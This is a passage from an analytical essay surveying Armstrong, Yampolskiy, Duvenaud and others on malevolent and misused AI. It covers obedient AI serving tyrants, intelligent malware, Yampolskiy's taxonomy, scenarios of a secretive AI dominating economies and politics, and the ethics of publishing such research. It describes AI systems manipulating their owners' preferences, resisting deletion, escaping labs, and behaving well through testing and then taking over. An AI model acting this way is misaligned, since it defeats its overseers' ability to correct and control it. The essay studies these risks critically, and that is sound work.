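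Armstrong's own work suggests that a machine loyal to a tyrant could exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he defends a narrower version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that an artificial agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals are independent. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. His examples include AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that is impractical to build, but he makes the same claim about physically possible machines. People usually conclude that an intelligent machine need not be kind, but by the same reasoning its goal could be to serve one cruel man, although nobody knows how to build such a machine.

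An obedient AI might also be easier to build than a good one, which requires an engineer to say what is good. The engineer could instead identify the owner and tell the machine to work out what he wants. Nobody would then have to write down the owner's values, which may be as complicated as anyone else's.

Daniel, a Goodreads reader who reviewed Armstrong in 2015, thought greater intelligence should make an AI easier to instruct. He wrote that the smarter of two people hired for a job usually figures out more reliably what you really want, and that an expensive lawyer earns part of the fee by correcting the client's request. Another reader noted in 2014 that AI researchers would think a machine that killed people to cure cancer had a very poor model of the world. Daniel meant his example to be hopeful, but good lawyers are just as useful to criminals.

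Daniel supplied the best objection to his own example when he asked why a person given a list of goals by a committee of ants would care what the ants wanted. Understanding the list would not make the person act on it. Armstrong adds that an owner's wishes can change, because the AI "will be compelled to change our preferences to best reach its goal". A machine that has to satisfy a tyrant could persuade him to want something easier, which would leave him delighted but no longer in charge.

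Armstrong later returned to manipulation, this time by systems much weaker than a superintelligence. The OECD's profile, *Stuart Armstrong*, lists a March 2023 article that he wrote with Matija Franklin, Rebecca Gorman and Hal Ashton. They argued that the European Union's AI Act needed to deal with manipulation because algorithms sometimes "hack" people's preferences and change the person. The remedy is a law that applies to the companies behind the algorithms.

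The difficulty of stating human values protects people least from someone who wants everyone dead. Someone who wants a utopia or an empire may not get it if the machine has the wrong goal. But if Armstrong is right that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal could destroy nearly everything people value, someone who wanted that result would not need to specify the goal carefully.

### Machines that obey well enough

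Armstrong's argument says little about the period of misuse that worried Barrat, before machines reach the human level.

Weaker machines have also turned out to be easier to instruct than the burning-building example suggests. In February 2016, a Goodreads reader called the example baseless, because a neural network can learn what a human is without anyone defining each part. The reader pointed out that nobody hard-codes every object a self-driving car should avoid, because the car learns from examples. This was a good objection, since modern language models also learn what people mean by "person" from huge numbers of examples rather than from a formal definition. A system that learns this way can still go wrong in situations unlike its examples, and learning what "person" means does not make it try to rescue one, but a criminal can often tolerate these failings.

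The same AI can be too unreliable to trust with a country and reliable enough to rob people. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI carries out 95% of its orders properly and bungles the rest at random. A swindler who has it write a thousand letters loses about fifty of them and hardly notices. If a government gives an equally reliable AI a hundred decisions, any of which would be catastrophic if it went wrong, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising the AI's reliability to 99.9% would raise that chance to about 90%, which still leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe.

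By 2026 people routinely gave language models long written instructions and got usable work back, and recorded cases of misuse show that some of those people were criminals. The models still misread requests, and they refuse some because their developers train them to. These refusals protect the public from customers who would misuse the models, but they give less protection from the developer, who can train them out. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on its owner's motives, which were supposed to be secondary.

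### Losing control to machines that obey

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the opposite assumption to Armstrong's. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did exactly what it was told. He expected machines to make people economically obsolete and politically marginal, and communication between machines to increasingly shape culture.

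Armstrong similarly predicts, in one extract, that people will have to turn more and more decisions over to the AI, until they are "out of the loop for all but a few key decisions". André's review explains that human control does not scale, so it slows the machines down and becomes a competitive handicap. For example, if two shipping companies use the same perfectly obedient AI but only one requires a manager to approve every route, the other will be faster and take its customers until it drops the manager too. Neither company would have given a bad instruction or wanted anyone to lose control. André also reports the book's point that once AI runs the built environment and people no longer understand how it fits together, it is hard to see how they would switch it off.

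Duvenaud argues that solving the technical problem would not be enough, which weakens the case for putting it first. But the argument does not make tyrants the main danger. Competition rewarded the shipping companies for removing people, so they would have done it even under kind owners.

Motives could matter more later, however. Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If obedient machines did all the work and fighting, that reason would largely disappear, and how people were treated would depend much more on what the ruler wanted.

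## What did Roman Yampolskiy's Artificial Superintelligence say about hostile people and hostile software?

Of the four authors, Yampolskiy had the best professional reason to think about attackers, because he ran a cyber security laboratory and people in that field assume that somebody is always trying to break in. Yet hostile people and hostile programs seem to take up a fairly small part of *Artificial Superintelligence*, and he made his strongest claims about AI built to do harm after the book came out.

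### A book made of papers

In *New Book on Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy (2013) told a mailing list of futurists that he had started writing the book and listed ten tentative chapters. He later kept nine of the titles almost unchanged, dropped a general introduction, and added a chapter on "efficiency theory", his attempt to unify information, computation and intelligence.

Some chapters had already appeared as separate papers. Peter, the blogger who called the book strange, complained that Yampolskiy had not adapted them to fit together and that some sentences seemed identical to ones in earlier chapters. A paper with the same title and headings as a chapter probably makes the same argument, so it is useful evidence of what the chapter says, though Yampolskiy may have revised the wording.

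According to Routledge's table of contents, the book starts with a theory of which problems demand human-level intelligence, then surveys the kinds of mind that could exist. Chapter 3 is about thieves. Chapter 4 covers addiction and mental illness in machines, including wireheading, in which a system gets its reward without doing the work. Chapter 5 covers the limits on how far a program can improve itself. Chapter 8 is about confining a superintelligent machine and communicating with it safely. No chapter title mentions malice, but we can't tell from the titles alone how often the subject comes up.

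Chapter 6 is mostly about accidents, judging by the paper it is based on. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes the paradox as the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Armstrong illustrated the same problem with the burning building. In Yampolskiy's example, a machine told to make all people happy might order plastic surgery to give everyone a permanent smile.

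The hostile people in that paper are mainly enemies of AI. Yampolskiy's survey of ways to prevent superintelligence begins with Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who attacked American university laboratories. It then turns to the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicted that a war between supporters and opponents of superintelligent machines would kill billions of people. Yampolskiy also mentions scientists who would let the machines replace humanity in the name of progress. He presents this last view as one more opinion in the debate, but it is also a security problem, because an employee who held it would already have a password.

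### Viruses that can think

Yampolskiy first described hazardous intelligent software in a 2012 paper on confining AI, "Leakproofing the Singularity", and he quotes the passage at length in the *Taxonomy*. Ordinary software controls stock trading, nuclear power plants, credit records and traffic lights, and he thinks one serious design flaw could bring disaster to millions of people. Viruses, worms and spyware are more dangerous because people design them to do damage, either directly or by sabotaging the legitimate programs that run critical systems. Malicious software has so far had less than human intelligence, but Yampolskiy writes that if it ever gained the abilities of real AI, the consequences would be "unquestionably disastrous".

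The passage does not explain what the extra intelligence would do, but the limits of ordinary malware suggest an answer. A worm that spreads through one flaw stops spreading when engineers repair that flaw, because it cannot look for another. A program that steals a million files cannot tell which of them matter. When malware meets an obstacle its programmer did not foresee, the programmer has to write a new version. An intelligent virus would not have these limits, because each copy could do the programmer's work itself.

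That is a good reason to expect worse malware, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Yampolskiy compares intelligent malware with unintelligent malware, but to predict disaster he would also need to compare intelligent malware with the defences. The owners of power plants could use AI to find flaws in their own software before an attacker did. The outcome would then depend partly on how quickly people install repairs. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers stays vulnerable for six months, even if an AI found the flaw and wrote the repair in an afternoon.

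An intelligent virus might also stop serving its author. If Omohundro is right about the drives of capable machines, a virus that could plan would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to delete it, including a criminal who had been paid the ransom and wanted to call off the attack. Software that began as malevolent AI in the strict sense could then do harm that nobody intended.

In the book, "Hazardous Software" is a heading in chapter 8, just after the section that introduces the confinement problem. The 2012 paper was about the same problem, so the passage very probably appears under that heading, perhaps with small changes. Its position suggests that intelligent malware is there as one more reason for strong confinement, and a reader might miss the separate warning about criminals.

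### How to prove that you have a superintelligence

The title of Chapter 3, "How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence So No One Else Can Steal It", echoes a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Manuel Blum about proving a theorem so that no one else can claim it. The chapter's headings match those of Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, which sets out the method in full.

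Yampolskiy thinks that a government agency or a large company will most likely build the first AGI, but that a "garage inventor" might do it, as Steve Jobs and Bill Gates changed computing while they were independent. The inventor would own something worth trillions of dollars and would be in danger, because powerful organisations would try to steal the system and might lock up the inventor to stop leaks or to get help understanding it. The book repeats a list of possible enemies that includes security agencies, the military, multinational corporations, rival scientists and foreign governments. The list covers ordinary criminals only with the phrase "anyone who understands the value" of the invention.

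Yampolskiy assumes that the inventor can hide the system through encryption, anonymity and a secret location. He then combines three ideas to let the inventor convince the world that the system exists without showing how it works.

One is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that they have a proof without revealing it. The prover divides the proof into pieces and hides each one with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A checker picks a piece at random, and the prover reveals it. No single piece reveals anything about the whole proof, but each sound piece makes it more likely that the rest are sound. If a tenth of the pieces were faulty, fifty random checks would miss every fault only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

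Another is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, often by asking visitors to read distorted letters. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined such a problem as hard if no current program can solve it with a given probability within a given time, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. Yampolskiy remarks that this definition leaves the question of what is hard to a democratic consensus among researchers.

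Yampolskiy wants a firmer standard and takes it from the theory in chapter 1. He calls a problem *AI-complete* if people can solve it and if a reasonably fast procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. A machine that could solve one AI-complete problem could then solve them all. He argues that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete.

A *SuperCAPTCHA* puts the three together in four steps.

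1. The examiners choose an AI-complete problem, such as describing a picture in detail, so that only a person or a machine with human-level intelligence can solve it.
2. They set so many copies that people could not finish in time. Yampolskiy suggests a test that needs 50 billion hours of human effort, with a limit of one hour. The world then had about 7 billion people, and all of them working together would have needed about seven hours.
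3. The inventor's hidden system sends back its answers.
4. Human graders check a random sample. Each good answer increases the public's confidence, as in a zero-knowledge proof.

His other example is describing 100 billion pictures in two minutes. If everyone on Earth helped, each person would have to describe about fourteen pictures, at roughly eight seconds each. That might be enough time for a short label but not for a detailed description, and nobody could organise the effort anyway, so he is right that the answers would have to come from a machine.

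### What would the test prove?

The method is meant to defeat thieves, but a spy agency that had copied the system would pass the same test as its inventor. The test would therefore prove *access* to an intelligent system, as the paper's title says, rather than invention, as the chapter's title says. At most, the inventor could show that they had the system on a certain date, before anyone else came forward.

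The inventor would also need a great deal of hardware. Describing 100 billion pictures in two minutes means describing more than 800 million a second. If one computer could describe one picture a second, the inventor would need over 800 million computers, and renting them would attract the attention that the secret location was supposed to prevent. Yampolskiy assumes that the owner can run any AI on faster and faster hardware, which is far more plausible for Google than for someone in a garage.

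The answers could be valuable to a thief. The checker in a true zero-knowledge proof learns nothing about the hidden proof, but the examiners in a SuperCAPTCHA receive 100 billion good descriptions of pictures. Yampolskiy notes that even failed attempts would produce useful labels for large datasets. Developers now train AI models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, so a rival could use the inventor's answers to build a partial copy of the system.

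Passing also would not show that the machine was generally intelligent. The theory of AI-completeness depends on the hardest cases, and describing a picture can be as hard as any other problem because the picture might show a page with an unsolved equation on it. But most pictures show things like dogs, streets and food, so a random sample measures how well a system handles ordinary cases. Within a few years of the paper, programs learned to caption ordinary photographs while still far below human level at most other tasks. According to *aCAPTCHA* (2026), generative models have since broken the text puzzles and deep learning has solved the picture puzzles that websites relied on.

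Yampolskiy's idea of using speed to rule out people has lasted better. *aCAPTCHA* proposes a test for websites meant only for AI agents, where a person can currently pose as an agent and post anything. Visitors would have to complete tasks that AI handles easily but that people can't finish within a strict time limit. Passing would show that a capable agent was at work, but not who had built it.

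Yampolskiy also worries about what governments and companies might do to the inventor and assumes that the inventor means well, which is unusual in a book about safety. Yet encryption and a secret location would protect a malicious inventor equally well, and would keep out inspectors along with thieves. Peter dismissed the chapter as a "cute game" for someone more interested in passing a computer science class than in making sure that the superintelligence didn't destroy the world. That is harsh, because theft is a real danger and few people were discussing it, but the method does protect the inventor's credit better than it protects everyone else.

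### Is it wrong to build AGI at all?

Chapter 7 contains a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Research is Unethical". In a blog post from the period, Yampolskiy (2013) based his case for review boards on the "serious and unmitigated dangers of AGI". This objection applies to the research itself, whatever the researchers' intentions, and fits his concern with accidents. It also conflicts with chapter 3, where he helps a lone inventor take credit for doing such research in secret. The contradiction is easier to understand in a book assembled from separate papers.

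He was equally critical of people who wanted to teach machines ethics. The chapter's first page, in O'Reilly's preview, lists many new fields, such as "machine morals", "roboethics" and "cyborg ethics". In the 2013 post he complained that most of their papers only argued over which moral code to install, such as a Kantian or utilitarian one. He thought no single code could satisfy all of humanity because moral norms differ between societies.

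Yampolskiy's alternative was safety engineering. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenge scientists to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values even while rewriting themselves. They also reject robot rights and think it misguided to treat every intelligent machine as a moral agent. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy similarly asks for systems that can prove they are safe.

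Engineering does not settle the disagreement about values, because somebody still has to decide which values count as friendly. Like alignment in general, a proof that a machine will keep its goals works for bad goals too. Yampolskiy and Fox ask for good values as well as the proof, but someone else could use the proof without the good values.

### A book about malevolent AI?

The book is connected with malevolent AI largely through what Yampolskiy wrote next. In a 2016 article for The Conversation about fighting malevolent AI, he mentioned the book but described it as "a general introduction to some of the most important subproblems" in AI safety. The World Economic Forum reprinted the article in June 2016 under a more exciting headline, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. He also wrote in the article that very few other people were studying malevolent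 AI, but he was referring to research he did after the book.

The reviewers Routledge quotes focused on subjects other than hostile people and hostile software. J. Beidler, writing in the library journal *CHOICE* in March 2016, thought the book was chiefly an attempt to measure progress in AI using AI-completeness. Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University highlighted the formal methods and the systematic confinement of superintelligent machines. Routledge selected these quotations, but it probably wouldn't hide the book's most alarming subject.

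Yampolskiy's own citations are better evidence. In the *Taxonomy* of November 2015, he argues that deliberate harm deserves more attention and writes that most AI safety work is about systems that are dangerous because of poor design. For the second claim he cites "Yampolskiy 2015", which could be any of four works in the reference list. The version published in February 2016, *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence*, uses numbered references, and the one given for this claim is *Artificial Superintelligence*.

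Five months after the book came out, Yampolskiy cited it to support the point that the field was preoccupied with accidents. He may have meant that the book surveys such work or that it is an example of it, but he is very unlikely to have meant that it was mainly about malice. In the same reference list, the source for the passage on hazardous intelligent software is the 2012 paper, not the book.

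Yampolskiy also did not claim that the book was a great success. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), a history of AI failures that draws partly on the book, calls it "average-selling" in a footnote. The paper's second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably the spelling checker in Microsoft Word.

In a later interview, UofL News' *Q&A*, Yampolskiy compared past AI to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or kill someone, depending on who holds it. He said that advanced AI makes its own decisions. That change moves the danger away from hostile people and towards the machine.

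## Is AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous kind?

In the *Taxonomy* of November 2015, Yampolskiy argues that intentional malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, and that an AI made malevolent on purpose is both the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. The claim rests mainly on one short argument at the end of the paper. Most of the paper classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous.

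### Eight ways for an AI to become dangerous

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and by whether that happened before or after deployment, when the system goes into use. The four causes are people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the system's surroundings, and the system changing itself. The table gives one of his examples for each of the eight combinations of cause and timing.

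| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a sign, and a system for curing cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Engineers copy an unvetted person's brain into a computer, greed and envy included | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Scientists extract a complete AI from an alien radio signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit of memory that keeps the system friendly |
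| The system itself | A "seed" AI that keeps improving itself starts to pursue its own goals | The system behaves well for years, passes every test and then takes over |

He admits that the boundaries are blurry, since problems can enter at both stages, most fit several cells, and "before" and "after" mean little for a system that keeps rewriting itself. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that he also tried to include every path, however unlikely or mild. Readers therefore can't use the table to judge which cell is most worrying.

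Yampolskiy calls the film plot in which machines become self-aware and rebel "probably the least likely path" to dangerous AI. This is hard to believe, because his table also includes aliens. He also considers a self-improving seed AI one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, and warns that it might become self-aware and ignore its rules.

The "on purpose" cells cover more than malevolent AI in the strict sense. Before deployment, they include people who write software to commit crimes so that the program takes the blame. Yampolskiy's example was a bot that Swiss authorities had seized for buying drugs and a fake passport online, although artists had built it for an exhibition. After deployment, they include people who lie to a system, order it to do harm, blackmail it by threatening its existence, or help it escape from a laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should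 be free. He expected companies to sell AI to which the buyer would "just add goals", making harmful orders much easier to give.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, distinguishes hacking an existing system from building an unethical one. It adds that people with no technical skill can corrupt a system that learns from its users. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because members of the public had taught it to make offensive remarks.

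### One changed sign

The cancer example shows how little a hacker might need to change. Suppose a system scores each option by the number of cancer cases it would lead to, with a minus sign in front, and picks the option with the highest score. A new drug would leave 40 cases, doing nothing would leave 100, and putting a carcinogen in the water would produce 900. The scores are −40, −100 and −900, so the system picks the drug. If a hacker deletes the minus sign, the scores become 40, 100 and 900, and the system picks the carcinogen.

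After the change, the system still has the same knowledge of biology and plans as well as before. A system that was better at preventing cancer will therefore be better at causing it. A bad actor who could never have built the system can thus turn years of other people's work into a weapon by changing a single character.

This can also happen without malice. A programmer could reverse the sign by accident, as one at OpenAI did in 2019, or a cosmic ray could change the bit that stores it. The resulting systems would be as dangerous as one made malevolent on purpose, although the three cases belong in different cells of the table.

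But a deliberate change is far more likely than an accident to hit the right spot. One gigabyte of memory holds about eight billion bits. If a single bit kept the system friendly, a random flip would have a one in eight billion chance of hitting it, while an intruder who knew its location could hit it every time and choose when. This is a good reason to take deliberate harm seriously, even if accidents can produce exactly the same machine.

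### The argument from the worst case

Yampolskiy argues that a malicious designer can include any flaw that a careless designer might include by accident, and can also add a harmful goal. He concludes that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type.

This is an argument about the worst case. If somebody could deliberately build every dangerous system that might arise by accident, the worst deliberate system must be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. But the two could be equally bad, and the argument doesn't show how dangerous the average accidental system is.

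A malevolent AI is quite possibly no more dangerous than an indifferent one like Barrat's Busy Child, since either could kill everyone. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy rank the things a malevolent superintelligence might do and call killing all humans arguably the worst for us, because nobody can undo it. They rank endless torture as less bad. By that ranking, malice adds little to the worst case. Someone who thinks endless torture is worse than death has more reason to agree with Yampolskiy that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind, because a machine is unlikely to torture people forever unless somebody wants it to.

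The premise also requires someone who is both malicious and very capable. An AI that hides its plans for years would have to be extremely sophisticated, and most people who want to do harm could not build one. Flaws can also offset each other, since a bug that would make a hospital's AI dangerous might stop a terrorist's AI from working.

Yampolskiy has better support for his other conclusion, that malevolent AI is the hardest to defend against. When an ordinary company's system goes wrong, the people closest to it usually want to fix it, and they can switch it off and give investigators the records. The makers of a malevolent AI would do the opposite, and Pistono and Yampolskiy expect them to give it defences against anyone who tries to repair it.

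Yampolskiy doubted that much could be done about deliberate dangers once AI was widespread. Some writers hoped that an early, benevolent superintelligence would become a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and stop anyone from building a malevolent one. He thought this would probably fail because the benevolent machine might arrive too late or have too little power. Still, the threat of prison deters some criminals, an advantage defenders don't have against accidents such as software bugs.

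The focus on malice also gave Yampolskiy an answer to critics of AI safety research, who had said that the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. That objection does not apply when somebody chooses a dangerous design. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher John Searle, who found it easy to imagine robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". Searle did not believe that computers had desires of their own, so his example shows that even someone who thought rebellion impossible could accept this danger.

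Eight years later, Yampolskiy's slides for a webinar (Yampolskiy, 2023, in *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来*) still describe deliberately dangerous AI as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

### Is the worst kind also the biggest risk?

A month before the *Taxonomy*, Stephen Hawking said "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", according to the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). He compared humanity to ants on land that somebody wants to flood for a hydroelectric project. A later article, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise said that the risk could come from deploying a powerful machine with unpredictable behaviour and possibly irreversible effects, even without "spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

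Yampolskiy could accept both statements, because they are about malice that arises in the machine, while he was worried about malice in its makers. The disagreement is about which danger should take priority, and to settle it we need to know how likely each one is as well as how bad.

A common way to combine the two is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of deaths it would cause. The figures below are invented.

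| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent AI | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Accident | 2% | 200 million | 4 million |
| Misuse | 50% | 1 million | 500,000 |

Malevolent AI is the worst of these disasters, killing five times as many people as an accident, but accidents are twenty times as likely and so account for four times as many expected deaths. Malevolent AI would be the larger risk only if accidents were less than five times as likely. Yampolskiy would be right with different figures, but he gives none, and they can't be derived from his argument about the worst case. If both disasters killed everyone, the more likely one would be the larger risk.

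The difficulty of defending against malevolent AI further complicates his case. Suppose some amount of money could either halve the risk of accidents or reduce the risk of malevolent AI by a tenth. With the figures above, spending it on accidents would save 2 million expected lives, compared with 100,000 if it were spent on malevolent AI. If little can be done about malevolent AI, that is a reason to work on something else. Yampolskiy could reply that few people were working on it, so the first efforts might achieve a lot, but he would then have to give up some of his pessimism.

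Later data do not settle how likely each kind of risk is. *The AI risk repository*, whose classification of causes grew out of Yampolskiy's, covers 1,725 risks described in 74 documents. In its March 2026 version, 35% of the classified risks are intentional and 35% unintentional. These percentages measure how often writers describe each kind of risk. The researchers did not record how likely or severe the risks were.

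Reports of real incidents are closer to what we need. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of incidents as intentional, and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. But people choose which incidents to report, and a language model classifies them. The incidents blamed on malicious people are mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and only 2% of all incidents occurred before deployment. This is some evidence that misuse is common, but hardly any evidence about the chance that somebody will build a malevolent superintelligence, because a very rare disaster may have no earlier examples to count.

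Yampolskiy had a better argument for studying malice, one that does not require ranking the dangers. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude in their 2016 history of AI failures that a safety mechanism must resist attacks by malevolent people to count as working. For example, a shutdown button that an angry employee can disconnect is a poor safeguard even if accidents are the larger risk.

### Obedience as a mistake

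One of Yampolskiy's examples does not fit the classification. It involves an Islamic State AI and its Western counterpart, each malevolent in the eyes of the other side. He says that the designers built both correctly, yet he puts both in the pre-deployment "by mistake" category.

If the Islamic State wanted a machine that punishes people for breaking its law, and got one, it would be difficult to say who had made a mistake. The machine's owners would think it was working as intended, while someone it flogged for drinking wine would consider the harm deliberate. Yampolskiy explains that the machine would not "enjoy universal acceptance as a good product", which makes the harm sound like a matter of consumer taste.

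He puts robot soldiers and military drones under "on purpose", but not the religious enforcer, although all of them do what their owners want. Perhaps he saw the enforcer as a sincere attempt to do good that outsiders would reject, but many soldiers would describe their drones in the same way.

I think the problem is asking how an AI *became* dangerous. That question works when a system departs from what its makers wanted, or when a hacker changes a system that used to be safe. But an AI that faithfully serves a cruel owner from the start hasn't departed from its intended purpose. Someone has to decide whose standard of safety to apply, and the table doesn't include that decision. Calling the case a mistake also suggests the wrong remedy, since more careful testing would make the religious police more efficient.

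*The AI risk repository* partly solves this problem by calling a harm intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The floggings would then be intentional, whatever the owners thought of them. But intention remains hard to identify when AI gives a few people or organisations too much power. The researchers classified 35% of such risks as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as unclear or unspecified. A company might become dominant because it planned to, or because it sold a good product and its rivals failed.

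Charisi and colleagues (2017) discuss differences in morality under the heading of dangerous and deliberately unethical AI. They warn of "cultural imperialism", in which the values of the society that supplies an AI affect how it behaves, and the AI then changes the values of the society that uses it. They recognise that an AI can impose its makers' values while working properly, but they still don't say whose values should take priority.

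### Who would want a malevolent AI?

Pistono and Yampolskiy discussed deliberate harm at greater length in 2016. Pistono was an independent researcher who had written a book about robots and unemployment. A grant backed by Elon Musk partly funded Yampolskiy's work. They wrote that hundreds of papers proposed ways to make AI safe, but as far as they knew, nobody had published one on how to make it malevolent.

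In *Unethical Research* they list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try:

- militaries that want cyber weapons and robot soldiers
- governments that want to control people or bring down other governments
- corporations that want an illegal monopoly
- villains who want to take over the world
- hackers who want to steal information or wreck computer systems
- doomsday cults
- depressed people who want to die by means of AI
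- psychopaths who want to be remembered
- criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame
- people who deny that AI is dangerous and are careless when they try to prove it
- unethical AI safety researchers who want to protect their funding

The deniers would cause an accident through carelessness, so they do not belong on a list of people who want to do harm. Including safety researchers is more uncomfortable, since the authors were AI safety researchers themselves. When Yampolskiy presented the work to general readers in The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, he dropped the villains and the depressed from the list, leaving nine. Charisi and colleagues restored all eleven the following year.

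The authors say that these groups would differ in competence, but they do not estimate what any of them could do. Such estimates matter because the groups that most want destruction usually have the least means to cause it. A doomsday cult might want to kill everyone but be unable to build an advanced AI, while a large government could afford one but would want its own population to survive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, which was horrible but far short of the cult's apocalyptic ambitions.

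An AI that anyone could buy and direct would reduce this protection. Pistono and Yampolskiy write that the damage in that case would depend on "whose bidding the system is doing". They add, more realistically, that the maker need not want to destroy humanity. Wanting to subjugate one group, or to gain an advantage over somebody, could be enough.

### What would it do?

The paper's economic scenario begins with unemployment. The paper cites estimates that machines could take 47% of American jobs and an average of 54% across the European Union, and predicts that governments will react slowly and inconsistently. A malevolent AI could offer its services online for almost nothing, and companies would use it to replace expensive workers. It could eventually run food markets, power stations, transport and finance, perhaps through a network of ordinary-looking companies whose human employees did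 not know what they were working for. According to the paper, such a network could dominate the market within a decade.

In politics, the AI would spread false information, set governments against one another and perhaps start several coups at once. It could learn how to influence people from personal data that spy agencies and websites had already collected. It could also lobby for laws that increased its power. On lobbying, the authors rely on legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that a tiny part of the American population can get laws passed against the wishes of the majority. They expect open military force only as a last resort, because people would notice it and organise a defence.

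These scenarios describe a patient, secretive machine, but the eleven kinds of makers hardly appear in them. A corporation seeking a monopoly would not want its AI to cause worldwide chaos, because the company would lose its customers. A cult might want the chaos but have no interest in food markets. The paper does not explain how the AI's plans would change with its owner. If Barrat's Busy Child replaced the malevolent AI, most of the story could stay the same, because Omohundro's drives could lead it to similar plans. The scenarios therefore illustrate loss of control better than they illustrate human malice.

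Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* objected that people had already done these things to one another, or threatened to, many times, and concluded that we had nothing to fear from machines that we shouldn't already fear from ourselves. This is roughly true of the types of harm. But a coup now needs willing officers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If one program could organise several coups without them, coups would become much easier to carry out.

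### Should anyone publish such a paper?

"Unethical Research" defends publication by comparing it to computer security research. Security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, which helps software companies repair weaknesses. Typically, a researcher finds a flaw, tells the company privately, waits for a repair and then publishes the details so that other companies can check their products for the same flaw. Yampolskiy adds in The Conversation that doctors study how diseases spread in order to fight them.

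Pistono and Yampolskiy promised to leave out details that would be "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable". As written, a detail had to meet all three conditions to be withheld, so they could still publish something useful to a criminal if it was obvious or could be fixed quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing any dangerous source code, much as security researchers wait for a flaw to be fixed before disclosing it.

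Nick Bostrom's idea of an *information hazard*, a harm that can come from spreading true information, suggests an objection to papers that collect scattered ideas about causing harm. Such a paper can help someone who would never have found or combined those ideas, and nobody can reliably withdraw it once people have copied it. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's paper on information hazards, and even list the release of hazardous information among the things a malevolent superintelligence might do.

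The comparison with computer security is weakest for flaws that can't be fixed. Part of the paper depends on how easily people are bribed or deceived, which no company can correct the way it corrects code. Publishing that part is therefore defensible only if the ideas were already obvious. Security researchers also learn from repeated failures, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker warn that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

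The medical comparison is not much stronger, because medicine has also had disputes over publishing dangerous research. In 2011 two research teams modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American biosecurity board first asked the journals to leave out important details but later relented, and both papers appeared in 2012. The researchers' aim of preventing a pandemic did not settle whether the instructions should be available to everyone.

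*Unethical Research* contains nothing comparable to those instructions. It has no code or working design, and it notes that a malicious designer could often do the opposite of what published safety advice recommends. If so, the hundreds of papers on safe AI already contained much of the same information. This makes the paper less dangerous, but also less useful to safety researchers, who already knew that advice.

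A list of obvious dangers can still help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one method that works and may think of it without help, while a defender has to consider all of them and can easily miss one. I therefore think publication was reasonable. The same reasoning would not justify releasing a working malevolent AI. The authors' rule about publishing solutions first also leaves open what a researcher should do with a dangerous discovery that has no solution.

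## What did the surveys of 2015 and 2016 say about who would own and use AI?

Most of the dangerous people on Yampolskiy's list would have to break into an AI system or build a harmful one. In *Surviving AI*, Calum Chace also worried about people who would do neither, because they would already own the machines. The book covers weapons and spying too, but in later work Chace returned most often to the danger that AI could lead to tyranny even if it works perfectly and is legally owned.

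### From automation to tyranny

According to a reader's detailed notes on Chace, the economic singularity could have two outcomes. An elite might own the means of production and suppress everyone else in a "dystopian technological authoritarian regime", or machines might produce so much that everyone could live well without working, which Chace and others call *radical abundance*.

The notes contain little about how an elite would get from owning machines to suppressing people. Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, a blog post that introduced the book, filled in some of the steps, and he added others in an interview that November with Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*. Put together, the argument runs like this:

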